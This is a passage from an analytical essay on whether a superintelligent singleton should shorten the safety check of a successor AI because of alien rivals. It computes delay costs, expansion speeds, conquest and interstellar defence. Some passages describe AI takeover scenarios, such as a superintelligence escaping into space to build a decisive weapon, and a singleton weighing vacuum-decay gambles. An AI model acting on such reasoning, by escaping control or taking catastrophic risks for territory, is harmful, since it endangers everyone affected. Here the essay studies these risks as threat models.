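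In the last of these worlds, a civilization from Earth would get about half of the territory it could have had without rivals. In the best-fitting world, it would get about a thousandth of the part of the universe we can affect.

### Were the steps hard?

In 2021, Hanson and his co-authors knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred. Mills and co-authors disputed it in *Science Advances* in 2025, arguing that humanity may have taken so long to appear because Earth itself had to change first. For example, complex animals need plenty of oxygen, and for most of Earth's history the air held too little. Once conditions were right, the next stage may have followed without extraordinary luck.

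In Hanson's terms, this replaces hard steps with delays, which use up time but don't add to the power *n*. If an Earth-like planet needs four billion years to become suitable and evolution then proceeds quickly, a planet that lasts ten times as long isn't a million times more likely to produce advanced life. Humanity then no longer looks so early, and there is little need for the deadline to explain our timing.

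This removes one reason for a singleton to believe in grabby civilizations, the argument from earliness. But if intelligence is not so unlikely, there should be more civilizations, and some of them might expand. Olson's model produces a universe full of expanders without any hard steps. Losing the argument from earliness would mainly leave the singleton less certain about the birth rate of expanders.

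### Expanders that nobody can see

The grabby aliens model assumes that expansion is visible. But an expanding civilization might occupy galaxies and leave them looking natural, letting life evolve there but stopping any newcomer before it became a serious rival. It might do this to hide from enemies, to study young civilizations, or because a sparse and uniform presence is easier to keep united. In that case we can infer very little from the empty sky, and quiet expanders could be here already.

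An obvious difficulty is that everyone in a civilization has to cooperate to keep it quiet. A single faction building Dyson swarms would give the whole civilization away, although a much stronger majority might be able to suppress it. If the first expander in a region happened to be quiet, however, it could impose silence on a volume a billion light years across, so not every civilization would have to be quiet by choice. The SIA also favours quiet expanders, because they leave room for more civilizations like ours. Olson mentions "stealth expansion" as a possible reason we see no expanders, but doesn't find it compelling.

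Quiet expanders would strengthen the case for haste only if they were still on their way to the Milky Way. If they already hold it, the singleton has lost the race for the galaxy, and they would be watching for a sudden launch in every direction.

### What a singleton could find out

Some of this ignorance is only due to a lack of good telescopes. One survey of 100,000 galaxies, which Sandberg and colleagues cite, found none where a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. The survey doesn't rule out civilizations that use less, and it didn't cover a vast number of galaxies. Olson and Ord leave open what fraction of visible expanders existing observations should have detected, and that fraction matters a great deal. Their formula gives the following results for someone who starts out undecided between speed limits of 10% and 90% of light speed, accepts the SIA, and then finds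 nobody.

| Share of visible expanders the search would have caught | Probability that the limit is 10% of light speed |
|---|---|
| none | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| all | 50% |

A singleton could get close to the bottom row. It would also know what to look for, since Olson calculates that the nearest visible territory should typically cover around 1% of the sky, give or take a factor of ten. One percent of the sky is about two thousand times the area of the full Moon. Hanson and colleagues predict that if expanders change their galaxies only slightly, careful astronomers would find long circular arcs at the edges of the altered regions.

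The singleton could also test engines. If everyone eventually runs into the same physical limits, as Olson assumes, it can roughly estimate its rivals' speed from the fastest probe it can build. But the faster the probes, the weaker an empty sky is as evidence that there are no rivals. If 90% of light speed turns out to be practical, the chance of seeing nobody is 73% on Olson's figures, even though expanders would on average have already filled half the universe.

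A singleton might learn more from biology. It could work out how life begins. It could also examine planets around nearby small stars, since Cook's SSA result depends on whether such planets are habitable. If it found that life begins on even one suitable planet in a thousand, the main calculation by Sandberg and colleagues would leave no chance of being alone in the observable universe. But that calculation assumes that intelligence arises on at least one in a thousand planets with life, and intelligence may be rarer than that.

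Most of this could happen during the thousand-year check of the successor. The useful discoveries would come from laboratories and from examining the light that already reaches Earth. Watching for longer would add almost nothing. In Cook's best-fitting world, the chance that light from a grabby civilization first reaches Earth in the next hundred years is one in twenty million, so over a thousand years it would be about one in two million.

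Olson finds that if a perfect search detected no expanders, their birth rate would still be uncertain by about three orders of magnitude. One detection would narrow the uncertainty to two orders of magnitude, and ten would narrow it to one. Since distance depends roughly on the cube root of the birth rate, a singleton that had searched the whole sky and found nobody would know the distance to its nearest rival only to within about a factor of ten. Further watching would not improve that estimate until the sky had changed, which would take hundreds of millions of years.

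## How much risk an earlier or faster expansion is worth

Even if a singleton knows the distance to its nearest rival only to within a factor of ten, it can work out how much it would lose from a delay for each possible distance. In a middle case, neighbouring civilizations start a billion light years apart, at about the same time, and expand at nearly the speed of light.

Three simplifying assumptions keep the algebra short: a territory's value is proportional to its volume, whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it permanently, and space doesn't expand. Ignoring the expansion of space doesn't change where the two frontiers meet, provided they do meet, because in comoving coordinates the expansion slows both equally.

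Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* compares ways of improving the long-term future but leaves out aliens. When a reader raised them, Ord answered that humanity is probably alone in the part of the universe it can affect, and gave a rough estimate of how much a year's delay would lose if it is not alone. The calculations here of waiting times, gains from speed and acceptable risks are based on that estimate, but they are new and nobody has checked them in print.

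### Half a light year every year

With a rival distance of *D* light years and a common expansion speed *f*, two neighbours that start together meet halfway, so each ends up with a territory about *D*/2 in radius. If one of them leaves a year late, the other has already covered *f* light years by then, and they divide what remains of the gap. The border therefore moves *f*/2 light years towards the latecomer's home. Its radius shrinks by the fraction *f*/*D*, and because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the delay cost is three times that:

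*k* = 3*f* / *D* per year.

At a billion light years and nearly light speed, *k* is three billionths a year, compared with Bostrom's figure of one billionth a year without rivals. A thousand-year check then loses about three millionths of the territory, and a million-year delay about 0.3%.

Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe, so a ball 500 million light years in radius would hold roughly 560,000 of them. The thousand-year check would lose fewer than two of those. A civilization with no rivals loses about three galaxies every year, but out of the full 20 billion.

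The same formula can be written without speed. The two frontiers close the gap at 2*f*, so they meet after *D*/(2*f*) years, and *k*, the loss from delay, is 1.5 divided by that number of years. Hanson and colleagues estimate that the meeting is 200 million to 2 billion years away, which puts *k* between 7.5 billionths and 0.75 billionths a year. If it is 2 billion years away, delay loses the singleton less to rivals than it does through the wasted starlight Bostrom describes.

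The loss would reach one part in a million per year only if neighbours were about three million light years apart, a little further than the nearest large galaxy is from us. Ord noted that the arrangement of individual galaxies makes a big difference at that distance. He called the whole estimate off-the-cuff and said he could be overlooking something, so it is worth checking against a more careful calculation.

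Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out the exact border between two civilizations that expand at the same speed. If they start together, it is a flat plane. If one starts later, it is a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the latecomer's home. Let *g* be the gap between the latecomer's home and its rival's frontier when the latecomer leaves, and *r* the furthest it could get with nobody in the way. In these symbols, Olson's formula for its final volume is

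*V* = (π*g* / 3*D*) × [2*r*³ + (3*r*² − *g*²/4)(*D* − *g*/2)].

When *r* is much larger than *D*, the part in square brackets hardly changes as the gap shrinks, so the volume is almost proportional to *g*. A year's delay reduces the gap by *f* light years and so loses *f*/*D* of the territory. That is a third of the estimate above, because a single rival blocks expansion on only one side.

The factor of three applies only to a civilization with neighbours on all sides, so the rough formula overestimates the loss for one with a single neighbour. With six neighbours, placed like the faces of a cube, the loss is about 3.8*f*/*D*, slightly more than the formula's estimate, because the corners of the territory are further from home and shrink faster.

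The break-even risk for skipping the thousand-year check is the added chance of total loss that would cancel out the benefit of the time gained. It is about three in a million if neighbours are a billion light years apart, compared with one in a million without rivals. If skipping the check adds even a hundredth of one percent to the chance of a flawed successor, the singleton's expected loss is about thirty times its gain.

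### When to stop checking

A thousand years was an arbitrary length for the check. The singleton would do better to keep checking until another year would lose more through delay than it would save by reducing risk.

Suppose the chance of a self-inflicted catastrophe starts at *R*₀ and falls exponentially with the time *t* spent checking:

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ e^(−*t*/*T*).

Here *T* measures how slowly checking works. If *T* is 100 years, the remaining risk halves about every 69 years. The total expected loss is roughly *R*(*t*) + *kt*, the first part falling as the check goes on and the second part rising. It is smallest when one more year removes exactly as much risk as it loses in territory, that is, when *R*/*T* = *k*. So the singleton should launch when the remaining risk is *kT*, and it gets there after

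*t* = *T* ln(*R*₀ / (*kT*)).

If the risk starts at 10% and *T* is 100 years, a singleton without rivals does best, at Bostrom's one billionth, to wait about 1,380 years and launch with a remaining risk of one in 10 million. With rivals a billion light years apart, it waits about 1,270 years and accepts a risk of three in 10 million. Fear of aliens therefore shortens the safety check by about 110 years.

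This happens because the wait depends on the logarithm of the delay cost, so tripling that cost always shortens the wait by about 1.1 times *T*, whatever the starting risk. When checking works quickly, it removes most of the risk early on, and so little remains by the last century of checking that skipping it would hardly matter.

When checking works slowly, rivals shorten the best wait considerably. With a *T* of 10 million years, they cut it from about 23 million years to 12 million and raise the accepted risk from 1% to 3%. Some questions about a successor might be that slow to answer. A test of whether a mind keeps its goals for millions of years may have to run for millions of years, unless a simulation can replace it. If *T* is more than about 33 million years, the singleton should not wait at all, because even the first year of checking saves less than it loses. Without rivals, that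 threshold is 100 million years.

An exponential decline may be too optimistic, because real testing tends to find the obvious flaws first and the rest take longer and longer to find. If the risk instead falls as *R*₀/(1 + *t*/*T*), again with *R*₀ = 10% and *T* = 100 years, the best wait without rivals is about 100,000 years, which leaves a risk of 1 in 10,000. Rivals cut the wait to about 58,000 years and raise the risk to 1.7 in 10,000. The best wait is therefore much longer than under exponential decline, and rivals shorten it by a larger fraction.

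A flaw that no test could reveal doesn't affect these waiting times, since waiting doesn't reduce the risk from it. A danger at home shortens them. If there is also a one in 100 million chance each year that something destroys the singleton before it launches, *k* becomes 11 billionths without rivals and 13 billionths with them. In the first example, rivals then shorten the best wait by only 17 years, because the danger at home already gives the singleton a stronger reason to hurry than aliens do.

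### What another percentage point of speed is worth

A year's head start moves the border by half a light year at most, while a faster probe can move it by millions. If the singleton travels at speed *v* and its neighbours at speed *u*, both as fractions of light speed, they reach the border at the same moment when *x*/*v* = (*D* − *x*)/*u*. The border is therefore at

*x* = *Dv* / (*v* + *u*).

Suppose everyone starts out with engines that reach 90% of light speed, and the singleton finds a way to reach 91%. Its border moves from 500 million light years to 502.8 million, and its territory grows by about 1.7%. The condition that Sandberg gives for accepting a delay also shows how long the singleton could afford to spend on the better engine. Over 500 million light years, the extra speed makes up for a delay of

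500 million × (1/0.90 − 1/0.91) ≈ 6.1 million years.

The next table repeats the sum for other speeds, with neighbours a billion light years apart who stay at the starting speed.

| Starting speed of both sides | Territory gained from one more percentage point | Delay that would cancel that gain | Territory gained by almost reaching light speed | Break-even risk for almost reaching light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
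| 50% | 3.0% | 20 million years | 137% | 58% |
| 80% | 1.9% | 7.7 million years | 37% | 27% |
| 90% | 1.7% | 6.1 million years | 17% | 14% |
| 99% | 1.5% | 5.1 million years | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The largest gains are rough, because a much faster civilization would also go around its neighbours and take the space behind them.

Speed is worth less to a civilization with rivals than to one that is alone. Without rivals, the volume it can reach grows as the cube of its probes' speed, so going from 90% to 91% of the speed of light adds 3.4%. If a neighbour is expanding from the other side, a 1% faster probe moves the border by only about half a percent, which halves the gain.

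That one percentage point of speed is still worth far more than an early start. Its break-even risk is about 1.6%, more than 5,000 times the break-even risk for skipping the thousand-year check. A singleton that did these calculations would have no interest in shortening the check, but it might be tempted to build a faster engine in a dangerous way.

If the only route to 91% were an experiment with a 1% chance of setting off vacuum decay, and the singleton had to decide immediately, the gamble would be slightly better than the safe option. A 99% chance of 1.7% more territory gives about 0.65% more expected territory than the singleton could have had safely. This result is alarming because a singleton that cares only about expected territory would risk everything it has, along with any neighbours the decay could reach, for slightly more volume.

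But the singleton can wait. If a million years of study could make the experiment safe, it would lose only about 0.27% of its territory by waiting, much less than the 1% risk. It should be willing to study for up to 3.7 million years. If study reduces the danger exponentially with a *T* of 100 years, the best plan is to run the experiment after about 1,050 years, when the remaining risk is about three in 10 million. So running the experiment at a 1% risk makes sense only if more time can't make it safer, for instance because the singleton already knows all the relevant physics and the risk is still 1%.

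The superintelligence could also launch probes at 90% of light speed while it continues its research. Faster probes that left at 91% within the next six million years would still reach the old border before the neighbours. The early launch protects the territory if the research fails or destroys the home system, but not if it triggers vacuum decay, which would overtake the probes.

Olson (2018) argues in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* that there is probably not much extra speed to find. Engineers already seriously consider interstellar probes that travel at 20% of light speed, and the resources needed must become infinite somewhere below light speed, so they have to rise steeply over a narrow range of speeds. Olson expects every mature civilization with plenty of energy to discover roughly the same practical limit. If that limit is high, the last row of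 the table applies, and no experiment with more than a 1.5% chance of disaster could justify the risk.

A singleton could also gain ground in more ordinary ways. Reaching 91% of light speed instead of 90% takes about 9% more launch energy per kilogram, which it could simply collect. It could also take a straighter route. On a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, Olson found that probes limited to hops of 60 million light years travel 1.1% further on average than the straight-line distance. If a singleton's neighbours travelled in such hops, it could send its own probes straight to the border. These would slow down a little as they coasted, but would still gain more than half as much territory as the extra percentage point of speed would.

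Even close to light speed, the obstacles are mostly ordinary engineering problems. Sandberg estimates that interstellar gas would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. A metre-long cylinder with a front of one square centimetre could reach about 99.995% before getting that hot. Switching to the cylinder would gain about half a percent of territory against neighbours limited to 99.7%, and at worst some probes would melt.

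### A rival that left first

The delay cost stays small in these examples because everyone starts together. Suppose instead that the neighbours left *h* years before the singleton. Their frontiers have already covered *fh* light years, so the remaining gap is *D* − *fh*. The border still moves by *f*/2 for each further year of delay, but the territory behind it is smaller. The delay cost becomes

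*k* = 3*f* / (*D* − *fh*).

As the frontier approaches, the denominator shrinks towards zero and *k* grows without limit. The table shows how this changes the best length of the check, assuming neighbours on every side expanding at nearly light speed, a starting risk of 10% and a *T* of 100 years.

| Gap left when the singleton could launch | Territory lost by a thousand-year delay | Best wait | Risk accepted at launch |
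|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion light years | 0.0003% | 1,270 years | 0.00003% |
| 100 million light years | 0.003% | 1,040 years | 0.0003% |
| 10 million light years | 0.03% | 810 years | 0.003% |
| 1 million light years | 0.3% | 580 years | 0.03% |
| 100,000 light years | 3% | 350 years | 0.3% |
| 10,000 light years | 27% | 120 years | 3% |

Each time the gap shrinks to a tenth, the wait gets about 230 years shorter. The singleton should launch immediately only once the gap is down to roughly 3,000 light years. By then the rivals would be deep inside the Milky Way, and that would matter far more to the singleton than gaining extra galaxies. With the slow checks, where *T* is 10 million years, the singleton should launch immediately once the gap is below about 300 million light years.

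In the faster of two scenarios that Hanson and colleagues tabulate, one civilization in a hundred meets a neighbour within six million years of its birth. Civilizations in that scenario expand at 75% of light speed, which implies a gap of about nine million light years. Even a civilization with a neighbour this close would lose at most 0.025% of its territory during a thousand-year check, and less if the neighbour approached from only one side.

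The singleton probably wouldn't know how unlucky it was, since an empty sky is only weak evidence against fast expanders. Seeing a rival wouldn't help much either. By the time the singleton sees a launch from a distance *D*, a rival expanding at a fraction *f* of light speed has already covered *fD*. At 90% of light speed, only a tenth of the distance remains.

Olson uses this to calculate what a newly visible rival would leave for the civilization that sees it. He assumes that both travel at the same practical speed limit and that the observer launches immediately. For a rival first seen three billion light years away, his formula gives these results.

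| Practical speed limit for both | Observer's territory compared with having no rival | Observer's territory compared with the best row |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of light speed | 55% | 21% |
| 60% | 27% | 85% |
| 75% | 16% | 100% |
| 90% | 6.4% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 9% |

Raising the maximum expansion speed for everyone helps the singleton up to about 75% of light speed. Beyond that, it helps the rival more, because the rival has been travelling at the higher speed for longer. With the rival's speed fixed, the singleton always does better by going faster, so it would benefit from a 75% limit only if physics imposed that limit on everyone.

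The rival's distance has surprisingly little effect on the size of the observer's territory. Over a wide range of speeds, the territory differs by a factor of less than two between a rival just outside the home supercluster and one eight billion light years away. A more distant rival has further to travel, but it has also been travelling for longer by the time its light reaches the observer.

Two visible rivals can block the observer in every direction before it reaches the limit set by cosmic expansion. If both are three billion light years away and appear at right angles in the sky, this happens at expansion speeds above 76% of light speed. If they are on opposite sides, the threshold from Olson's formula is only 29%. These are best cases for the observer, because he assumes that it sees both rivals at the very start of their expansion and that no unseen rivals are on their way.

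Seeing a rival should be the event most likely to make a singleton panic, but most of the loss in the last table is already certain by then. At 90% of light speed, the observer keeps 6.4% of the territory it would have had alone, even if it launches immediately. With one rival, each further year of delay loses about *f*/(*D*(1 − *f*)) of that remaining territory, or three billionths. This is the same fraction as with unseen neighbours on all sides, a billion light years apart, who start together. A thousand-year check would therefore lose only three millionths of the remaining territory.

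### When the spacing is unknown

All these calculations assume the singleton knows the distance, which it may not. Sandberg considers how to aim probes when the distance is unknown. If rivals appear at random with a known density, most of the space worth racing for lies at about their typical spacing. Nearer galaxies are likely to be free but few, and more distant ones are likely to be taken before a probe arrives. The nearest rival will usually be closer than the typical spacing, at about 55% of it on average.

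If the density is unknown, Sandberg suggests spreading the effort across distances up to the cosmic horizon. If the singleton considers every order of magnitude of density equally likely, the priority of a distance *r* is proportional to 1/*r*, so it should give the range from 10 million to 100 million light years about as much priority as the range from 100 million to a billion.

The same uncertainty applies to the length of the check, and a simple average can make the case for hurrying look stronger than it is. Suppose the singleton gives equal probability to every order of magnitude of *D* between three million and 33 billion light years. At nearly light speed, the simple average of 3*f*/*D* over that range is about 107 billionths a year. The average is that high because of the crowded cases, where *D* is a few million light years and each year's delay loses a comparatively large fraction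 of the territory.

But in those crowded possibilities there is hardly any territory to lose. A singleton that wants as many galaxies as possible should average the galaxies lost, and then divide by the average number it could have had. That gives

*k* = 4.5*f* / *D*_max,

where *D*_max is the largest spacing it considers possible. With 33 billion light years, the answer is about 0.14 billionths a year, nearly 800 times less than the simple average. It is even below the loss that Ord calculates for a civilization with no rivals, so the shrinking horizon would be the larger concern.

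Suppose the singleton is 99.9% sure that its neighbours are 10 million light years apart, with a 0.1% chance that they are 10 billion light years apart. The larger distance would give it a billion times as much territory, so that case contributes a million times as much to the expected total despite being unlikely. The singleton should therefore check its successor for as long as it would if it were certain of the larger distance, even though this will probably lose it a few extra galaxies in a crowded universe. This holds only if a billion times the territory is worth a billion times as much to it.

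## Whether latecomers lose territory or lose everything

A singleton that spends a thousand years checking its successor loses only a few galaxies, as long as whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it. If a neighbour could take occupied galaxies, a latecomer might lose its home and everything it had settled. An estimate of three billionths a year for the loss from delay would then be too low.

Olson assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first owns all of it. Probes multiply exponentially once they land, so they fill a galaxy in less time than it takes to fly to the next one, and rivals would rarely have to share. In a rough calculation, neighbours start a billion light years apart, travel at nearly light speed and need 125,000 years to fill a galaxy. The galaxies that both sides reach within 125,000 years of each other then make up about 0.04% of each territory.

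But Olson also assumes that nobody wants to fight, and offers his model as a starting point for others who want to add conflict.

### Burning what an invader wants

Sandberg thinks conquest wouldn't be worthwhile, because the occupants of a star system can destroy its resources before an invader takes them. A mature civilization in his model can turn matter into energy, so it could release everything it holds into space. He therefore treats every settled system as safe from conquest.

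Suppose a system is worth *W*, an invasion costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, and a fraction *u* of the resources survives the fighting. The invasion pays only if

*s* × *u* × *W* > *c*.

If the occupants destroy everything, *u* is zero and no invasion is worthwhile. But if invading takes few resources, the destruction has to be extremely thorough. Launching one 15-tonne probe at 80% of light speed takes about two millionths of a second of the Sun's output. An invader that can also turn matter into energy would get hundreds of millions of times that much from a single ten-billion-tonne comet left intact. Scorched earth therefore deters an invader only if the occupants can also make the invasion take a lot of resources.

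Destroying a system takes time, too. To turn the whole Sun into radiation within a thousand years, the occupants would have to make it shine about 15 billion times as brightly as it does now, comparable to an entire galaxy. An invader that arrives by surprise, or with much better technology, might capture most of the system before the occupants could destroy it.

The threat also has to be believable. Occupants who are certain to lose everything have no reason to hold back, but an invader could offer to leave them a tenth of the system, and they might prefer that to ruining all of it. A singleton could prevent such deals by building copies that always destroy what they are about to lose. That rule would be dangerous in billions of unsupervised copies, since one that mistook a harmless neighbour for an invader would destroy its own territory.

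Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources. An attacker that strikes out of fear, as in the dark forest game, or because it hates what the defender stands for, wants the system destroyed anyway, so the occupants' threat to burn it does little to deter an attack. The threat works much better against a runaway AI that only wants material, which is the sort of neighbour Olson thinks accidents could produce.

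### Attack and defence between galaxies

How many resources an invasion takes depends on how hard it is to attack across such distances. In a 2026 talk, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies. Each side commands the energy of its whole galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent. Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage.

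The attacker's most frightening weapon is a laser powered by collectors around many stars. On Wiblin's figures, it could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond, and no warning could arrive before the beam. But an attacker in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, sees its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to reach them.

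An attacker can predict the positions of stars and planets five million years ahead accurately enough to hit them, but not the position of anything that changes course. If a habitat drifting between the stars changes its speed by one metre per second, slower than walking pace, it will end up about 160 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected over that time. To be sure of hitting it, the attacker would have to cover about 600 trillion Earth-sized spots. Wiblin therefore recommends taking hydrogen out of stars and spreading it among billions of habitats on random, shifting orbits.

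A defender may see a projectile coming at a large fraction of light speed and be able to push it off course. A sideways push of one metre per second, a year before impact, makes it miss by about 31,000 kilometres. If the projectile is travelling at 90% of light speed, giving it that push with light alone takes roughly 170 million times less energy than the attacker spent on the launch, provided all the light hits it. But the projectile can steer back on course, so the defender also has to blind its sensors or damage its engines.

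Invasion ships do worst at the start of a war. They have to carry fuel for braking, and the exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. When they arrive, they face an enemy with all its industry nearby, while their own is millions of light years away.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a critique of Millidge's physics, claims that he gets the spreading of laser light wrong by ten orders of magnitude, but says his conclusion may still hold. This spreading is a serious problem for the attacker. To focus infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre on an Earth-sized target in Andromeda, a laser array would have to be about 4.5 million kilometres wide, some twelve times the distance to the Moon. A civilization that surrounds stars with collectors might manage this, but if it scattered the lasers thinly across that width, most of the light would miss. Correcting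 the error should therefore help the defender, whose lasers fire over much shorter distances.

The assumption of equal technology is a bigger worry, because a new singleton might have a neighbour hundreds of millions of years older. If technology has a ceiling, the singleton can catch up, but Wiblin's argument gives little reason to think it is safe until then. He says a civilization is most vulnerable while it is on one planet, because anyone with a galaxy's resources could probably destroy it with a single beam.

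Defence is also weaker over short distances. When a laser fired from ten light years away arrives, the information used to aim it is 20 years old, so the target has had much less time to move than a more distant one would. No defence would stop vacuum decay, however long a civilization had spent preparing. If it can be triggered, any civilization able to do so could destroy itself and every neighbour its light can reach.

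Wiblin thinks most galaxies will stay with whoever settles them first, and he expects a "land grab" over a few million years to decide who owns what. A latecomer would then lose the galaxies that others reach first and keep the rest. The small loss from delay depends on this assumption, though a land grab also sounds like a reason to hurry.

### How much warning there would be

After seeing a rival start to expand *d* light years away, a singleton has *d*(1/*f* − 1) years to prepare before the first probes arrive, where *f* is the probes' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The table ignores the expansion of space, which would lengthen these times.

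| Where the rival started | Warning at 90% of light speed | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion light years away | 111 million years | 10 million years | 1 million years |
| 100 million light years | 11 million years | 1 million years | 100,000 years |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 280,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |
| 100,000 light years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |

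Suppose a rival from a billion light years away expands at 99% of light speed. When light from the start of that expansion reaches the singleton's home, the rival's frontier is 10 million light years away. If the singleton finishes its thousand-year check and then launches at the same speed, it still meets the rival about halfway. Even if Andromeda lay directly in the rival's path, the singleton would get there first and have about five million years to fortify it.

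While it checks the successor, the singleton can build defences at home, put dust in the path of incoming projectiles and scatter backups of itself. Wiblin thinks humans could almost certainly place backups of their civilization on random orbits around the solar system within a thousand years. A superintelligence could presumably do this faster, using designs it already trusts.

A rival that started nearby leaves less warning time, and one that keeps the stars it settles looking natural may leave none. The fastest rivals lose the least by hiding. A rival travelling at 99.9% of light speed from a billion light years away could remove all warning by hiding for a million years, which would waste only about 0.1% of the value of its hidden galaxies.

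### Adding conquest to the cost of delay

Suppose that for each year the singleton waits, there is a chance *q* that somebody overruns it who would have failed if it had launched. Conquest is a total loss, so *q* adds directly to the delay cost:

*k* = 3*f* / *D* + *q*.

Only attacks that an earlier launch would have defeated count towards *q*, because the singleton can't save itself by hurrying if a rival would win regardless.

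The table uses this *k* in the earlier formula for the best length of the check. The calculation assumes that neighbours are a billion light years apart and expand at nearly light speed, that the risk of a self-inflicted catastrophe starts at 10%, and that *T*, which measures how slowly checking reduces that risk, is 100 years.

| Yearly chance of conquest that launching would avert (*q*) | Best wait | Risk accepted at launch |
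|---|---|---|
| none | 1,270 years | 0.00003% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,125 years | 0.00013% |
| 1 in 10 million | 920 years | 0.001% |
| 1 in a million | 690 years | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460 years | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 230 years | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | none | 10% |

The singleton should launch at once only when a year of waiting adds more risk of conquest than the first year of checking removes. That happens when *q* is at least about *R*₀/*T*, or 1 in 1,000 here. If *T* is 10 million years, the threshold falls to about 1 in 140 million, because each year of checking removes so little risk.

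If the risk falls more slowly later on, as *R*₀/(1 + *t*/*T*), the threshold is the same, but moderate values of *q* shorten the best wait more. A *q* of 1 in 100 million cuts it from about 58,000 years to 28,000.

In the faster scenario that Hanson and colleagues tabulate, one civilization in a hundred meets a neighbour within six million years of its birth, an average chance of about 1.7 in a billion per year. Even if every such meeting ended in conquest, and launching early always prevented it, adding a *q* of this size would shorten the best wait by only about 45 years.

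Wiblin adds that since nobody has destroyed the Earth in the past billion years, somebody is unlikely to do so in the next thousand. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if somebody had, we wouldn't be here to notice. An attacker might also ignore a planet of microbes and strike when a superintelligence appears. However, neither news of the superintelligence nor a weapon can travel faster than light, so an attack made in response could arrive during a thousand-year check only if it came from within 500 light years.

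A *q* of 1 in 1,000 would mean that conquerors typically arrive within a thousand years, so the singleton would need evidence of an enemy very close by to justify a value that high. If a distant rival's probes are due in 10 million years, they can't overrun the singleton this century, so *q* stays close to zero until their arrival is much nearer.

### Whether expanding makes a singleton safer

This favours an early launch only if launching early provides protection. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes how a civilization could lose by staying at home. In its scenario, one of several superintelligences attacks by escaping into space and using the resources there to build a decisively large weapon, which defenders who stayed on Earth can't match. The paper proposes that defenders gather at least enough resources to beat anything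 an attacker could build.

A singleton has no such enemy at home, but it could create one by launching a flawed successor. The successor would be out in space with all the resources it could find, while its maker was still mostly on one planet. The reason for collecting resources early is therefore also a reason not to hand them to a mind the singleton hasn't finished checking.

Sending probes to other galaxies also does little to protect home, since any help from Andromeda would take at least five million years to arrive. Nearby settlements, which the singleton can build while the intergalactic launch is on hold, can help much sooner. They provide more energy for its lasers and more sites for its telescopes, and they force an attacker to search more places.

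Expansion could also invite an attack by making the singleton easier to see and more threatening. A retaliatory strike from a civilization a billion light years away would arrive at least two billion years after the launch. Closer neighbours could respond soon enough to matter, and they would have bright, predictable targets if the singleton had built Dyson swarms around every star it reached.

The safest kind of expansion is therefore fairly slow to set up. Mobile habitats use energy less efficiently than Dyson swarms, and a mind scattered over great distances thinks more slowly because its parts must wait for each other's signals. A singleton rushing to claim as many stars as possible would be tempted to skip these precautions, which would leave its large empire easy to destroy.

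### Outrunning pursuit

Even if the pessimists are right that no galaxy can hold out against a determined attacker, a latecomer might escape. Armstrong and colleagues think a fairly small spacefaring group could get away from a stronger one if it can expand its manufacturing to use whatever resources it finds and can copy some mental processes. The stronger group could prevent this by expanding first and occupying the places the weaker one might flee to.

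Because space is expanding, an escape can be permanent. Sandberg points out that a group is out of reach for ever once it has settled beyond the furthest point its pursuers can get to. It can even do this with slower ships, if its head start is large enough. Suppose the fugitives keep up a steady speed *v* and the pursuers a speed *u*, both as fractions of light speed. Directly away from the pursuers, the fugitives escape if their head start is more than

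(*u* − *v*) × 16.5 billion light years.

If the fugitives travel as fast as their pursuers, any head start is enough to escape. If the pursuers are one percentage point faster, the fugitives need a head start of 165 million light years. A singleton that expects to flee would therefore gain more from research on engines than from leaving a thousand years earlier.

Suppose a rival starts a billion light years away, travels at 90% of light speed and takes every galaxy it can ever reach. The singleton launches at the same speed as soon as it sees the rival. If first arrival gave permanent ownership, Olson's formula would leave the singleton about 800 million galaxies, using Ord's count of 20 billion in the reachable universe. If the singleton can't defend any galaxies, it keeps only those it can reach and the rival never can. By a rough calculation, that leaves about eight million, all near the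 edge of its reach and in a patch covering about 5% of the sky. At 99% of light speed, it would keep about 0.1% of what Olson's formula gives it.

The probes would need nearly 90 billion years to reach even the closest of these refuges. The Sun will be long dead by then, though small stars will still be shining. The singleton would have lost its home and about 99% of the territory it could have held under the rule of first arrival, but its successors could carry on somewhere no enemy can follow.

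The thousand-year check hardly changes this outcome. When the singleton first sees the rival, the frontier is 100 million light years away, and a thousand years brings it only 900 light years closer. The singleton would lose roughly 140 of the eight million refuge galaxies, or about 0.002%, by waiting. That is about 18 billionths of the refuges for each year of delay. Even in this war, which it is certain to lose, the singleton should still check the successor for about 1,090 years before sending it to safety, given a starting risk of 10% and a *T* of 100 years.

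## Whether the race between AI laboratories is a good comparison

People who worry about a race to superintelligence usually mean one between laboratories on Earth. A lone superintelligence with alien rivals seems to face the same pressure to cut its testing short. Whether it does depends on what drives the race on Earth, and on how much of that would still apply between rivals a billion light years apart.

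### Trading safety for a better score

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum μ. The team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

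A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets the other important number, μ, as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When μ is large, skill decides the race and skimping on safety gains little.

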